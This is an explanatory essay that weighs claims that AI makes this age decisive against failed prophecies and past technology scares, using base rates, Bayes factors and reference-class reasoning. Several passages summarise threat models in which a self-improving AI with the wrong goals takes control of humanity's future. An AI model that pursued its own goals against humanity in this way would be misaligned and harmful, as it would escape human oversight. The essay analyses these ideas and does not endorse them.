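# Do claims that AI makes this age decisive differ in kind from failed prophecies?

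## What is being claimed about AI, and why do failed prophecies bear on it?

Some philosophers, researchers and founders of technology companies believe that, because of artificial intelligence (AI), what happens in the present age will largely determine humanity's long-run future. This is the pivotality claim. People in many earlier ages believed the same of their own time, on religious or secular grounds, but the transformation or catastrophe they expected did not come. These failed prophecies are an obvious reason to distrust the pivotality claim. Its defenders answer that it differs in kind from them because it rests on measured trends and a known causal mechanism, has the support of technical experts, and does not rely on revelation or a fixed date.

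### Parfit's hinge and two routes to it

The phrase "hinge of history", often used for a decisive age, comes from the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) traces the idea through three decades of Parfit's work. In 1984 Parfit wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In 2011 he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", and that if humanity acts wisely over the next few centuries, it will survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" and could then spread through the galaxy. He added that what matters most now is to avoid ending human history. In a 2015 talk at Oxford, he went further. He said that if the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings, this may be the critical period in the history of the universe, since only humans could start a galaxy-wide civilisation,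 and they could still "blow it".

Parfit mostly asserted this. MacAskill found only one argument for it, in the 2015 talk. The argument is that a species on one planet is much more exposed to dangers such as a large asteroid than a species on many planets, so the most dangerous time is before people spread to other planets.

MacAskill describes two pictures of history that would make the claim true. He calls one the Time of Perils, a term from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Nuclear weapons gave humanity the power to destroy itself, and biology may soon give it the power to make pathogens that could kill everyone. In this picture, the danger falls within a few centuries, either because people have become wise enough to handle their technology or because they live on several worlds. The picture supports the claim only if all its parts hold. If some later century will be more dangerous than this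 one, that century matters more. If the danger stays high permanently, humanity probably has no long future to protect. And if nobody can reduce the danger, people alive today have no decision to make about it.

The other picture is Value Lock-In, in which someone invents a technology that lets the agents alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely and so control the rest of the future. This need not involve extinction.

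MacAskill then narrowed the claim to help decide whether people who care about the far future should spend their money now or invest it, given that a fund earning 5% a year in real terms grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. He defined the hinge of history as the time when a unit of resources, spent directly, can do the most expected good. A pivotal time may not meet this definition. If a hunter-gatherer once had the chance to shape the whole human future but could not have known it, MacAskill would call that moment pivotal but not influential, because nobody alive could have used the chance on purpose.

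In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) points out another consequence of the definition. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives, because it places people today among the most influential of an astronomical number who will ever live. For Parfit, survival was the open question. On MacAskill's wording, somebody who knew that this was the hinge would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, which is close to the opposite of what Parfit meant. When MacAskill concluded in 2020 that the claim was probably false, largely because so few people out of so many could hold such a position, he was rejecting his own version of it.

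### How AI enters

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, estimated about a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning one from which humanity's prospects would never recover. MacAskill notes that Ord attributed almost two-thirds of that risk to superintelligent AI with the wrong goals.

But AI matters most to the lock-in picture, through the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. On their view, as MacAskill presents it, people will in the coming decades or centuries build an AI that can improve its own intelligence, and each improvement will make it better at producing the next. Within perhaps days or weeks, its intelligence could exceed that of the rest of humanity combined. Its own goals could then determine what happened to the human species and to every resource within reach. If its makers had managed to give it human values,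 human preferences would govern the use of those resources instead. Either way, the transition would decide everything that followed. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that this was probably the last challenge humanity would ever face, "whether we succeed or fail".

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a more cautious version of the claim in his *"Most important century" series* (2021). His argument requires AI systems that can automate scientific and technological work, which he named PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), but not a single machine that outgrows humanity in a week. More such systems would produce more ideas, which would produce more resources, which would fund more systems. He judged it more likely than not that somebody will develop something like PASTA this century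 (summary on his blog, Cold Takes, *The "most important century" blog post series*).

Karnofsky also gave "most important century" two meanings, with rough odds for each if PASTA arrives this century. In the weaker sense, this century is the last chance for humans as they are now to shape the transition to a world they no longer run. He gave this at least a 50% chance. In the stronger sense, the century fixes the values of a stable civilisation that fills the galaxy for billions of years, and he gave this at least a 25% chance. He also thought PASTA more likely than not to arrive this century, so the unconditional odds are above 25% for the weaker sense and above 12.5% for the stronger. He did not mean these figures to be precise, and they are far less certain than a prophecy.

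Karnofsky also observed that claims made in different ages to be living in the most important period could all be true, because the periods get shorter as change speeds up. The first complex animals, had they been able to talk, might have said they lived in the most important eon, the one in which humans would emerge. Someone in the Scientific Revolution might have claimed the most important millennium, and someone today might claim the most important century. This complicates comparisons with the past, since an earlier claim of this kind is not false merely because a later, shorter period also mattered a great deal.

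The period that proponents call decisive has kept getting shorter. Parfit spoke of the next few centuries and Karnofsky of one. By 2025 MacAskill had largely moved away from his earlier scepticism. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he took seriously the prospect of human-level AI within three to five years. He also said that the next five or ten years really were special, because AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy into a large one, which can happen only once. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, did not share many of his views. In *Import AI 458* (May 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of trying to get his mind right with "living through the singularity", a common name for the point at which technological change outruns human understanding. A shorter period makes the claim more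 useful to anyone who has to act on it, but also makes it sound more like earlier prophecies.

Some people take the idea seriously without thinking it probable. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with Ord, Ord thinks AI systems improving AI systems will probably not set off an intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating, self-reinforcing progress. But he finds the possibility credible enough to justify preparing now.

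### Catastrophe, abundance and decisiveness

The pivotality claim is that AI makes this the decisive time, whether it causes a catastrophe or brings abundance. People often combine this claim with a prediction that one of those outcomes will happen, but the claim doesn't depend on either prediction.

Each of these beliefs could be true without the others. An AI-designed pandemic might kill hundreds of millions of people without settling the human future, if the survivors rebuilt much as before. AI might end most disease and make everyone rich while later generations stayed as free as ever to change course. Or a tolerable, mediocre regime might entrench itself permanently, which would make this age decisive without making life very good or very bad. The beliefs necessarily overlap only in the case of extinction, because if AI killed everyone, that would settle the human future too.

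The separation matters for how the claims can fail. A prophecy that the world will end in a given year fails if the world outlasts that year. Karnofsky states the pivotality claim in a form that allows utopia, dystopia "or anything in between", so neither disaster nor plenty would refute it. The claim also concerns billions of years that no living person will see. Within their lifetimes, people can check only the forecasts that the claim relies on, above all AI timelines, which estimate when AI will reach some stated level, usually as probabilities spread over years.

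### The objection from past failures

Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, deliberately combined all three beliefs. He imagined a man who announces that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200. The man says that if people are ready, they will have heaven on earth and their descendants may fill the galaxy, but otherwise they will die or get hell on earth. Briggs wrote that most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety have this form. He gave such arguments a weight close to zero because humanity has heard many claims of the same form, all of them wrong so far.

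The simplest objection is that people have often believed their own age would decide everything, and they were wrong, so the people who believe it today are probably wrong too. Making this argument requires no knowledge of AI, which is why it appeals to people and also why it annoys those it is aimed at.

The belief also appears outside religion. Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin in the third century BC, urged him to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". MacAskill quotes the line as an example of how important one's own time can seem. Qin did unify China, but the dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later. The literary critic Frank Kermode, writing in *Partisan Review* in 1966, when the fear was nuclear war, observed that even scholars who study crises as recurring events tend to single out their own as the great one. He doubted that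 his contemporaries differed from their predecessors: "If the evidence looks good to us, so it did to them."

Defenders of the AI claim offer four disanalogies, features said to separate their case from the failures. Each has met with a rejoinder.

1. Computing power and AI capability follow measured trends, whereas prophets had signs and portents. The rejoinder is that earlier prophets also thought they had evidence, and that a rising curve for computing power is not a measurement of humanity's fate.
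2. AI has a causal mechanism, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The rejoinder is that a mechanism can be coherent on paper and still stall in practice.
3. Many technical experts take the claim seriously. The rejoinder is that expertise in building AI is not expertise in forecasting it, a subject which, as Karnofsky concedes, has no settled field or expert consensus like that of climate science.
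4. AI forecasts appeal to no revelation and name no fixed day. The rejoinder is that secular predictions have failed without any revelation, and that nobody can catch out a forecast with no date.

### Two senses of "differ in kind"

Even if all four disanalogies are real, they answer the objection only if they involve a feature that is common among true claims of this sort and rare among false ones. Claims can also differ in kind simply by having different features, as a claim about computer chips differs from one about angels, but a difference like that doesn't by itself bear on whether they are true.

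Kermode's remarks show how easily the two senses can be confused. He thought it childish to say, in a discussion of how people behave under the threat of the end, that nuclear bombs are more real than armies in the sky. That may be right about anxiety, but the bombs are more real, and anyone who wants to know whether a war will happen, rather than how people feel about it, has to start from that fact.

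A fire alarm in a block of flats makes the second sense exact. Say that the alarm has rung 100 times and that 2 of those times there was a fire. The 100 past alarms are the reference class, the set of cases with which the caretaker groups a new alarm in order to judge it. The share of real fires among them, 2%, is the base rate. Tonight the alarm rings again, and the caretaker smells smoke on the stairs. Suppose that he would smell smoke in 90% of real fires and in 10% of false alarms, when somebody has burnt the toast. The smell is then nine times as probable if there is a fire as if there is not, and that ratio is its Bayes factor. The rule for using it is short:

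odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The odds of a fire were 2 to 98. Multiplying them by nine gives 18 to 98, a probability of about 16%. The caretaker should go and look, although a false alarm is still more likely.

Suppose instead that the landlord has fitted a new bell, so tonight's alarm sounds unlike any of the hundred before it. This is a striking difference in the first sense. But the new bell would sound the same with or without a fire, so its Bayes factor is 1 and the probability stays at 2%. The choice of reference class can matter as much as the evidence. If the caretaker had counted only alarms after midnight, when hardly anyone makes toast, he might have started from a much higher figure than 2%.

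Each of the four differences between AI claims and failed prophecies could be evidence that the AI claims are true, or could have no bearing on whether they are. Comparing true claims that an age is decisive with false ones would help show which features matter, but there are hardly any such claims that people agree were true. Anyone who says that measured trends distinguish the true claims therefore has to use evidence from a related class, such as technology forecasts, or argue directly that the trends would probably look different if the claim were false.

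Any two cases differ in something, so there is also a risk of choosing the features after the fact. MacAskill's change of mind eases this worry somewhat. In 2020, when he was still a sceptic, he complained that the arguments for a decisive present were informal, generally did not extrapolate trends, and rested on no well-understood mechanism. In 2025, his reasons for changing his mind included the well-documented growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Because he had asked for trends while still a sceptic, it is less likely that he picked them to fit a belief he already held. But this is only one person's list, and the trends he cites are evidence about how soon powerful AI will come, much more than about whether its arrival would settle anything permanently.

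## Which past predictions should AI claims be compared with?

Briggs gave AI claims almost no weight because every past claim of the same form had failed. His conclusion depends on which claims count as having the same form. A commenter on his Effective Altruism Forum post asked whether he meant only religious claims that the end is near, or any claim that a great change is near. The commenter agreed that supernatural prophecies have a bad record, but thought the wider class would include some claims that came true, and described three.

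In 1942 a physicist warns that atomic weapons are coming, perhaps in 10 years and perhaps in 100, and that humanity might go extinct if nobody prepares. In January 2020 a doctor says that a new disease could spread across the world and kill millions unless the authorities lock down a whole province. In 1519 a scout tells the Aztec court that strangers have landed from giant boats, and a few priests think that the god Quetzalcoatl may have returned. The court dismisses the news because these priests have often said that the sun might not rise tomorrow and have been wrong every time, and the invaders soon destroy the Aztec civilisation.

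Briggs answered that he meant any claim that "a god-like creature is coming, possibly quite soon" and will bring either heaven on earth or ruin. He called this class narrower than all transformative change and broader than a class tied to one technology. Another reader thought the Aztec story fitted even this description surprisingly well, at least the part about ruin. The reader could think of far fewer real cases that fitted the part about heaven on earth. The reader's closest example was Commodore Perry's expedition, which opened Japan to foreign trade in the 1850s.

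The three examples are true warnings of great harm, but not true pivotality claims. Atomic bombs arrived within three years of 1942, but extinction did not follow. Covid killed millions of people without settling humanity's long-run future. The Aztec state ended, but it was one society among many. The examples also came to mind because they are famous disasters, while false alarms are easily forgotten. The commenter added that sudden European invasions may outnumber predictions of religious apocalypse, which would raise the base rate of upheaval. But this compares events with predictions. Estimating how often warnings come true requires counting warnings, including the forgotten ones.

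It is also unclear how many independent predictions Briggs's class contains. The same commenter raised this question about messianic claims, since Christianity accounts for the best-known ones and most religions have no hidden god about to return and transform the world. If a thousand preachers base their predictions on the same book, their failures are weaker evidence about other people's predictions than a thousand unrelated failures would be.

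Briggs later softened his conclusion. He was still convinced that messianic claims about AI are very likely wrong, but he acknowledged that people from cultures shaped by Judaism, Christianity or Islam may simply use the messianic form to express their hopes and fears about AI. He warned against becoming complacent as a result.

### How four classes have fared

Predictions of a supernatural end to the world have all failed. Some Christians expected the Rapture, in which God takes believers up to heaven, in September 2025, but it did not happen.

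Predictions of secular upheaval are harder to judge because half of a prediction can come true. Marxists expected a revolution and then a classless society. Revolutions came in Russia and China, but the classless society did not. Anyone who counts only promises of a new world will find no successes. But people who expected the world to stay much the same have also been repeatedly wrong for two centuries. Sceptics and enthusiasts can therefore each choose a reference class in which the other side has never been right.

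No technological catastrophe has ended civilisation, though some of the people who predicted one were right about the weapons. There are fewer such predictions than many people suppose. It is hard to find anybody who expected trains or electricity to end the world, though sceptics about AI sometimes say that people did. Victorian doctors speculated that the speed and jolting of trains might drive passengers mad. New Yorkers were outraged about overhead electric wires in 1889 after one killed a lineman, John Feeks, in public view. These people feared local injury and death, and the New Yorkers had good reason to.

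The widest class is all warnings of great harm, and many of those were right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896 and the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898. But the agency picked its cases because the hazards were real, so its list cannot show how often such warnings are right.

The same people can also belong to classes with opposite track records. *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses climate scientists as its example. If they count as mainstream scientists, their findings deserve great trust, and their critics can expect the low success rate of contrarians. But climate scientists seem much less reliable if they count as people who predict disaster. AI researchers who warn about their own work can likewise be placed in either class.

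### Technological apocalypses since 1914

The strongest case for a pattern is in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 Palladium essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry. His subject is the belief that technology will soon destroy civilisation, so he leaves out religious millenarian movements, which expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia. He finds no popular belief of this kind before the First World War. Some nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would end, but the public hardly noticed.

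After 1918, many people feared that another war would destroy civilisation. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that air power would do most of the damage. In the war that followed, bombers burned Dresden and Tokyo. Around 7% of Europe's people died, which Landau-Taylor puts at about the same share as in the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century, but civilisation survived. From 1950 people feared bombs that would make the whole planet radioactive. Later they feared famine and exhausted resources, then a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block the sunlight, and then a planet too hot for human life. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, they began to fear AI as well.

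Landau-Taylor thinks each of these fears took much the same course. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound given their assumptions. Some of them then argue, less rigorously, that it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the vivid version without the caveats. The public waits for twenty or thirty years and then loses interest, usually without anyone refuting the original argument. He thinks the mistake is always in moving from "possible in principle" to "soon", and that people who forecast an AI catastrophe are now making it.

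These cases are much better evidence than a collection of silly fears, because the people in them were educated, the technologies were mostly real, and many of the predictions extended real trends. Still, the cases did not all fail in the same way. Baldwin was right about the bombing but wrong that it would end civilisation. Nobody has tested the nuclear winter prediction directly, because there has been no large nuclear war. Landau-Taylor relies on smoke from the Gulf War oil fires of 1991 and Canadian wildfires in 2017, which he says did not behave as the models implied. Global warming is still under way, so it is too early to judge the gravest warnings about it. Landau-Taylor credits the normal operation of industry with ending smog and acid rain, but he also notes that most wealthy countries made the clean-up compulsory, which they did after people had warned about pollution.

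Landau-Taylor accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time, and he wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits rather than infer that the next warning must be false. The pattern in the Palladium essay is a good reason to discount public alarm and to distrust the word "soon", but a much weaker reason to doubt that a given technology could do enormous harm.

The fear of nanotechnology, which he mentions only in passing, may be the closest precedent for the fear of AI. In the early 2000s some technologists expected machines that could build things atom by atom, and worried about arms races and "grey goo", a swarm of self-copying machines that would consume everything. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a campaigning group, expected the technology within about ten years and wanted a single international body to control it. The engineering turned out to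 be far too hard. Some of the people who had taken the idea seriously, including Yudkowsky, later warned about AI in similar language. The failed prediction was that the machines would arrive. Because they were never built, we don't know whether they would have been dangerous.

### The argument from coffee

Others compare AI with any new thing that people once feared. In the October 2025 essay *The Doomers Were Right*, the pseudonymous blogger algon33 recalled that the AI researcher Yann LeCun had compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. The argument is that people once expected coffee to cause great trouble, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe too.

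Scott Alexander, another blogger, replied that people have also worried about things that did happen, so anyone who uses the argument has to show that AI is more like coffee than like those things. He considered two other arguments its users might have meant and objected to both. The first was that most technologies turn out fine, but their examples also included overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. The second was that the world has never ended. He objected that the scares they cited did not predict that everyone would die, and that people have been right to fear mass death before, as in the Second World War. He also thought neither argument explained why anyone would bring up coffee.

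Alexander then noticed the same fault on his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard discovered how to make one. Alexander had liked this story as a warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. But an expert's mistake about nuclear physics doesn't show that superintelligence is possible. A single example refutes only a claim of complete certainty. Supporting a rule of thumb such as "most scares are false" would require showing that false alarms outnumber neglected dangers, and Alexander suspected that nobody had done this and perhaps nobody could.

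He also thought that an example's weight depends on how it was found. A worry about coffee drawn at random from all past worries would be slight evidence that worries tend to be groundless. But if somebody chose it because it was groundless, it is almost no evidence, since everyone already knew that there had been at least one such worry. This reply is decisive against single anecdotes. It is weaker against Landau-Taylor, who has a series of similar cases and an explanation of why they recur, though he too chose his cases knowing how they had turned out.

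Coffee was a poor example of a failed prediction in any case. Kings and queens feared coffee houses because rebels might meet there. Rebels did, and what they organised there contributed to the Glorious Revolution in England and to the French Revolution. algon33 found that other famous scares were also partly right. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did weaken people's memory for long poems, much as Socrates had feared. In algon33's opinion, television and the internet did damage people's ability to read complex works. The people who gave these warnings foresaw a real harm but missed benefits that algon33 thinks outweighed it. They also exaggerated the harm, as someone would have done by predicting that coffee shops would "destroy society" rather than just "ferment rebels".

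Readers objected that algon33 had chosen examples as selectively as the people who bring up coffee. One mentioned warnings that gay marriage would lead to legal bestiality and that the game Dungeons & Dragons would lead to Satanism, neither of which came true. Another pointed out that all of algon33's examples concern social or moral decline, whereas the worry about AI is catastrophe. Both objections seem right, and the essay is little help in estimating the odds of an AI catastrophe. It does show that a prediction judged a failure as a whole can count as a partial success when its parts are judged separately.

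### Two counts that disagree

Two pairs of researchers have tried to count past cases instead of relying on anecdotes, and they reached nearly opposite results. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, wanted to predict how the alarm over global warming would turn out. For *The Global Warming Alarm*, they searched the literature and asked experts for similar alarms, which gave them 71 candidates. They kept the 26 that met three criteria: somebody had forecast a human catastrophe from human effects on the physical environment; experts, politicians and the media had endorsed the forecast; and people had called for strong action. They judged none of the 26 forecasts accurate.

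The statistician Andrew Gelman found the method appealing, but in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), he disagreed with how Green and Armstrong had marked the two cases he knew something about. They had marked the warning about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon saves lives. Gelman understood that it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. They had given the same mark to the fear that electrical wiring causes cancer, but he thought the right mark was "no effect".

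He also doubted the comparison, since radon can do only limited damage and the feared effects of global warming are far larger. But he was open to learning about large dangers from small ones, as long as the extrapolation was an explicit part of the model. The same condition would apply to anyone who uses past fears of railway madness to judge claims about human extinction.

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in a 2013 volume from the European Environment Agency, collects 88 cases that somebody had called regulatory false alarms and concludes that only four of them were. One was the American response to swine flu in 1976, which led to some deaths and diverted resources from other health risks. About a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain.

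The definition of a false alarm explains part of this result. A case counted only if regulators had acted on it and scientists later had high confidence (at least 67%) that the danger was absent. The fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism did not count because no regulator had acted on it. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised the original study of the 88 cases for using questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as "real".

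Neither count can serve as a base rate. Green and Armstrong graded the warnings harshly, at least where Gelman could check them. Hansen and Tickner started with alleged false alarms, so their count can't show what share of all warnings are false. Both studies also deal mainly with pollution, food and medicine, where the harm had limits. Using either figure as the prior probability of an AI catastrophe would mostly mean adopting somebody's views on environmental regulation.

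### Warnings that people heeded

Even a fair count would mislead if it treated every disaster that didn't happen as a false alarm. Before 2000, many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and programmers warned that systems would fail at the turn of the century. They worked on the problem for more than a decade, and governments spent billions. The United States and Russia cooperated to prevent a glitch in an early-warning system from setting off a nuclear launch. When 1 January 2000 passed quietly, many people decided that the danger had been imaginary.

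People still disagree about this case, known as Y2K. Some say the spending was excessive, because countries that did little to prepare also had little trouble. Others answer that those countries had few computers or used software that Western companies had already repaired. But engineers could test whether a given system was at risk before the new century began, by setting its clock to the last second of 1999 and checking what failed.

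The ozone layer is a clearer case. The first credible warning about CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, came in 1974. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. Someone who judged that warning by whether the ozone layer had disappeared would count it as a failed prophecy.

A warning should count as heeded only if there is separate evidence that the danger was real and that somebody did something that would have reduced it. Y2K and ozone depletion meet this test, although people can still argue about how much of the Y2K spending was necessary. Nuclear war is a doubtful case, since nobody knows how much the warnings helped prevent it. Without such a test, anyone who wrongly predicted the end of the world could claim to have prevented it. If AI turns out well after years of safety work, people will probably argue about how much of that work was necessary, as with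 Y2K.

### Predictions that nobody could record

Anyone alive to check past predictions of human extinction will find that none came true, whether the danger in past centuries was tiny or large. So the failure of those predictions is less reassuring than it sounds. People disagree about how much less, because a very dangerous history would have been less likely to leave anyone alive to check.

This survivorship effect hides possible successes but no failures. If a group has announced the end of everything ten times and people are still here, it has been wrong ten times, and the fault lies in its methods. The effect also applies only to predictions of extinction. If a promised utopia had arrived, billions of people would have been around to record it. If famine had killed hundreds of millions in the 1970s, or bombing had ended European civilisation as Baldwin feared, the survivors would have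 known. Even the Rapture, as Christians usually describe it, would leave most of humanity behind as witnesses.

Survivorship bias affects only predictions that everyone will die, because no one would be left to record that they had come true. Few of the failed predictions in this debate were of that kind, so the bias explains few of the failures. It doesn't explain the failures in Briggs's messianic class either, because every claim in that class also promises heaven on earth, which people would be alive to see. It matters for the pivotality claim only where AI is supposed to kill everyone. People would still be alive to see the outcome if one group used AI to make its values permanent, or if AI made everyone rich.

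Smaller catastrophes can help avoid the problem, because when one society ends, others usually survive to record it. Somebody in thirteenth-century China who said that the Mongols would come and destroy the existing order would have been right. A historian could ask how often people in such places gave warnings, and how often the warnings were false, but the surviving records are probably too thin for a good answer. Some of the worst disasters also likely came without warning. For example, nobody in the Americas could have predicted what smallpox would do there after 1492.

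### The missing dataset

Several people have asked for a proper record of past predictions. marcel2, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked a number of people who work on AI safety whether anyone had compiled past predictions of doom from new technology, and none knew of such a list. marcel2 proposed paying a researcher up to $20,000 to make one within about two months. For each prediction, the list would record whether several of the people building the technology had thought it dangerous, and whether the warning could have withstood scrutiny at the time.

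Those two columns would separate cases that would look alike in a plain list of technological scares. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists checked the idea and agreed there was no danger. Szilard, by contrast, discovered how to make a nuclear chain reaction and later spread the warning about bombs designed to poison the planet with fallout.

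No such dataset seems to exist yet. The closest for AI is Boys Who Cried AI, a small website with 37 forecasts made between 1958 and 2026. It collects dates that prominent people gave for human-level AI, superintelligence or the collapse of much of the labour market, so most entries are about timing and few are warnings of harm. Its description covers forecasts that have failed and forecasts that are still open, but not any that came true, so the site can't be used to calculate a success rate.

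A useful dataset would gather warnings from old newspapers and journals regardless of what happened next. It would also classify the parts of each warning separately, because a claim like the one about AI combines several kinds of prediction. The forecast that very capable AI will arrive soon belongs with other technology forecasts, including the one about nanotechnology. The warning that it could do great harm belongs with warnings about asbestos, radon, Y2K and the atomic bomb, which have often proved correct. The claim that the outcome will permanently determine humanity's future belongs with prophecies and the claims made about revolutions, none of which is agreed to have come true. A good record in one class does not support claims in another, and AI can make this age decisive only if at least the first and third claims are true.

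## How much should the record of failure lower our confidence?

Nobody has counted past predictions well enough to give a base rate, but the most careful argument against the claim that this age is decisive doesn't need that count. MacAskill started with the number of people who will ever live, asked how likely anyone is to be among the most influential of them, and only then considered human error. Failed prophecies matter at that last step, as evidence of how easily people mistake their own time for the decisive one.

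### A very low starting point

A prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence for it. MacAskill set his using Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption, under which people should reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who ever lives. In a population of n people, the prior probability of being among the m people with the most of some quality is then m/n. Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so a Scot who knows nothing else about himself should put his chance of being among the 100 funniest at 100 in 5.4 million.

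MacAskill's version of the hinge claim is that people alive today are among the million or so most influential people ever, in a civilisation that will one day spread to the stars. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, so even at a billion people per century, 10,000 trillion people are still to come. Settling one star in a thousand across the Milky Way would raise that to a trillion trillion. The prior would then be one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. MacAskill also calculated the prior for a much smaller future of a hundred trillion people. He got 1 in 100 million, and used that figure when he asked how much evidence the claim would need.

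A claim with a low prior can still be credible if the evidence for it is strong enough. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior of about 1 in 10^68, yet anyone who sees the cards laid out can be confident of their order.

### Why the claim is "fishy"

Suppose instead that the dealer turns over the cards and they are in perfect order, two to ace in each suit. A shuffled pack is exactly as likely to produce this order as any other. But this order has a rival explanation, that nobody shuffled the pack, which makes it far more probable. MacAskill calls a claim fishy when it is improbable and another explanation that is not too improbable would produce the same evidence.

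For the hinge of history, the other story is poor reasoning. He put it as an inequality, in which ≫ means "is much greater than" and the upright bar means "given":

P(reasoning badly) × P(seems like the hinge | reasoning badly) ≫ P(reasoning well) × P(seems like the hinge | reasoning well)

Hardly anyone lives at the hinge of history, so people who reason well will rarely believe that they do, but people who reason badly can believe it in any age. Invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose 1 person in 100 million is among the most influential and knows it, and 1 in 100 of everybody else wrongly believes it. There are then about a million mistaken believers for every correct one, so somebody who knows only that he holds the belief has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

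MacAskill had reason to expect mistakes of this kind, because people see what is happening around them much more vividly than the distant past or future. His example is Li Si, who told the king of Qin that this was the one moment in ten thousand ages. Li Si argued that Qin was strong enough to sweep the feudal lords away like dust from a kitchen stove, but that they would recover and form an alliance against the king if he waited. He was right that Qin could beat them. If he made a mistake, it was in claiming that such a moment comes only once in ten thousand ages. He was also trying to hurry a king, so the phrase may be better evidence of how advisers talk than of what they believe.

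The other reason is confirmation bias. MacAskill counted himself and Parfit among the people who wanted the world to do more to prevent extinction and might therefore overstate the danger without noticing. In an earlier version of the argument, the 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he also listed technologies he thought people had feared too much, including the bicycle, the train and nuclear power. He called these "just anecdotes" and wished somebody would study the matter properly. The published chapter omits the list and mentions only "some track record of being badly wrong".

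The fishiness objection applies to everyone who concludes that their own age is decisive, whatever their argument. But as MacAskill acknowledged, its strength depends on how far people can trust their own reasoning on the subject. It would be much weaker against someone whose way of reasoning rarely produced false alarms.

### How strong the evidence would have to be

As in the example of the fire alarm, a Bayes factor is a ratio of two likelihoods:

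Bayes factor = P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

MacAskill's footnote on the term gives a different ratio, in both the 2020 working paper and the chapter published in 2022. That ratio is the probability that the claim is true given the evidence, divided by the probability that it is false given the evidence. These are the posterior odds, meaning the odds after taking the evidence into account. This seems to be a slip, because his calculation works only with the usual definition.

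Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 means raising the odds from 1:99,999,999 to 1:9, which requires evidence with a Bayes factor of about 11 million. MacAskill rounded this to 10 million. By comparison, a randomised controlled trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for publishing a medical result as significant, gives a Bayes factor of about 3 on reasonable assumptions, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive.

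In 2020 MacAskill thought the evidence that the present is decisive fell far short of what was needed. He objected that the arguments were informal and lacked trends or well-understood mechanisms to support them. They weren't based on data, since they mostly concerned future events, and few outside critics had examined them in depth. He saw no reason to give such arguments much more weight than one well-run trial, let alone three million times as much. He acknowledged that he hadn't gone through Bostrom's and Ord's arguments in detail, so he was judging the type of argument more than any one of them.

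MacAskill's complaint is useful because it shows what a defender would need to distinguish the AI claim from failed prophecies: measurements, a mechanism that people understand, and outside critics who had looked hard for a flaw. Endorsement by experts doesn't quite meet the last requirement, since experts can endorse an argument that nobody hostile has examined. MacAskill didn't ask that the claim be free of revelation or a fixed date.

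His 2019 calculation was gentler. It started from a prior of 1 in 100,000 that this is the most influential century, and estimated the two likelihoods directly. He put the chance of people seeing signs that this is the most influential century at about 1 if it is, and about 1 in 100 if it isn't. The second figure would be right if people in just one of the past 100 centuries had strong-seeming evidence that theirs was the decisive time. He thought one was a conservative count, given the births of the great religions, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the world wars. The Bayes factor is then at most 100, which raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If ten centuries had looked decisive, the factor would be only 10.

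Taking everything together, including some general arguments that the present is unusual, MacAskill put his own probability in 2019 somewhere between 0.1% and 1%, and called this range "very made-up and very unstable". The later chapter has no such estimate, which one reader regretted in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*

### Mogensen on the prior and on influence

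Mogensen traced the very low prior to the assumption that humanity will survive, which he had found in MacAskill's version of the claim. The obvious fix is to assume only that the expected number of future people is vast, but this changes how the prior is calculated. Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or still to come. In each possible future, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is 1/N. The right prior is the average of these fractions, E(1/N), not one divided by the average population, 1/E(N).

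The two can differ greatly because a short future makes 1/N large. Mogensen supposed a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive were the last. The prior is then at least 10% of 1 in 7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

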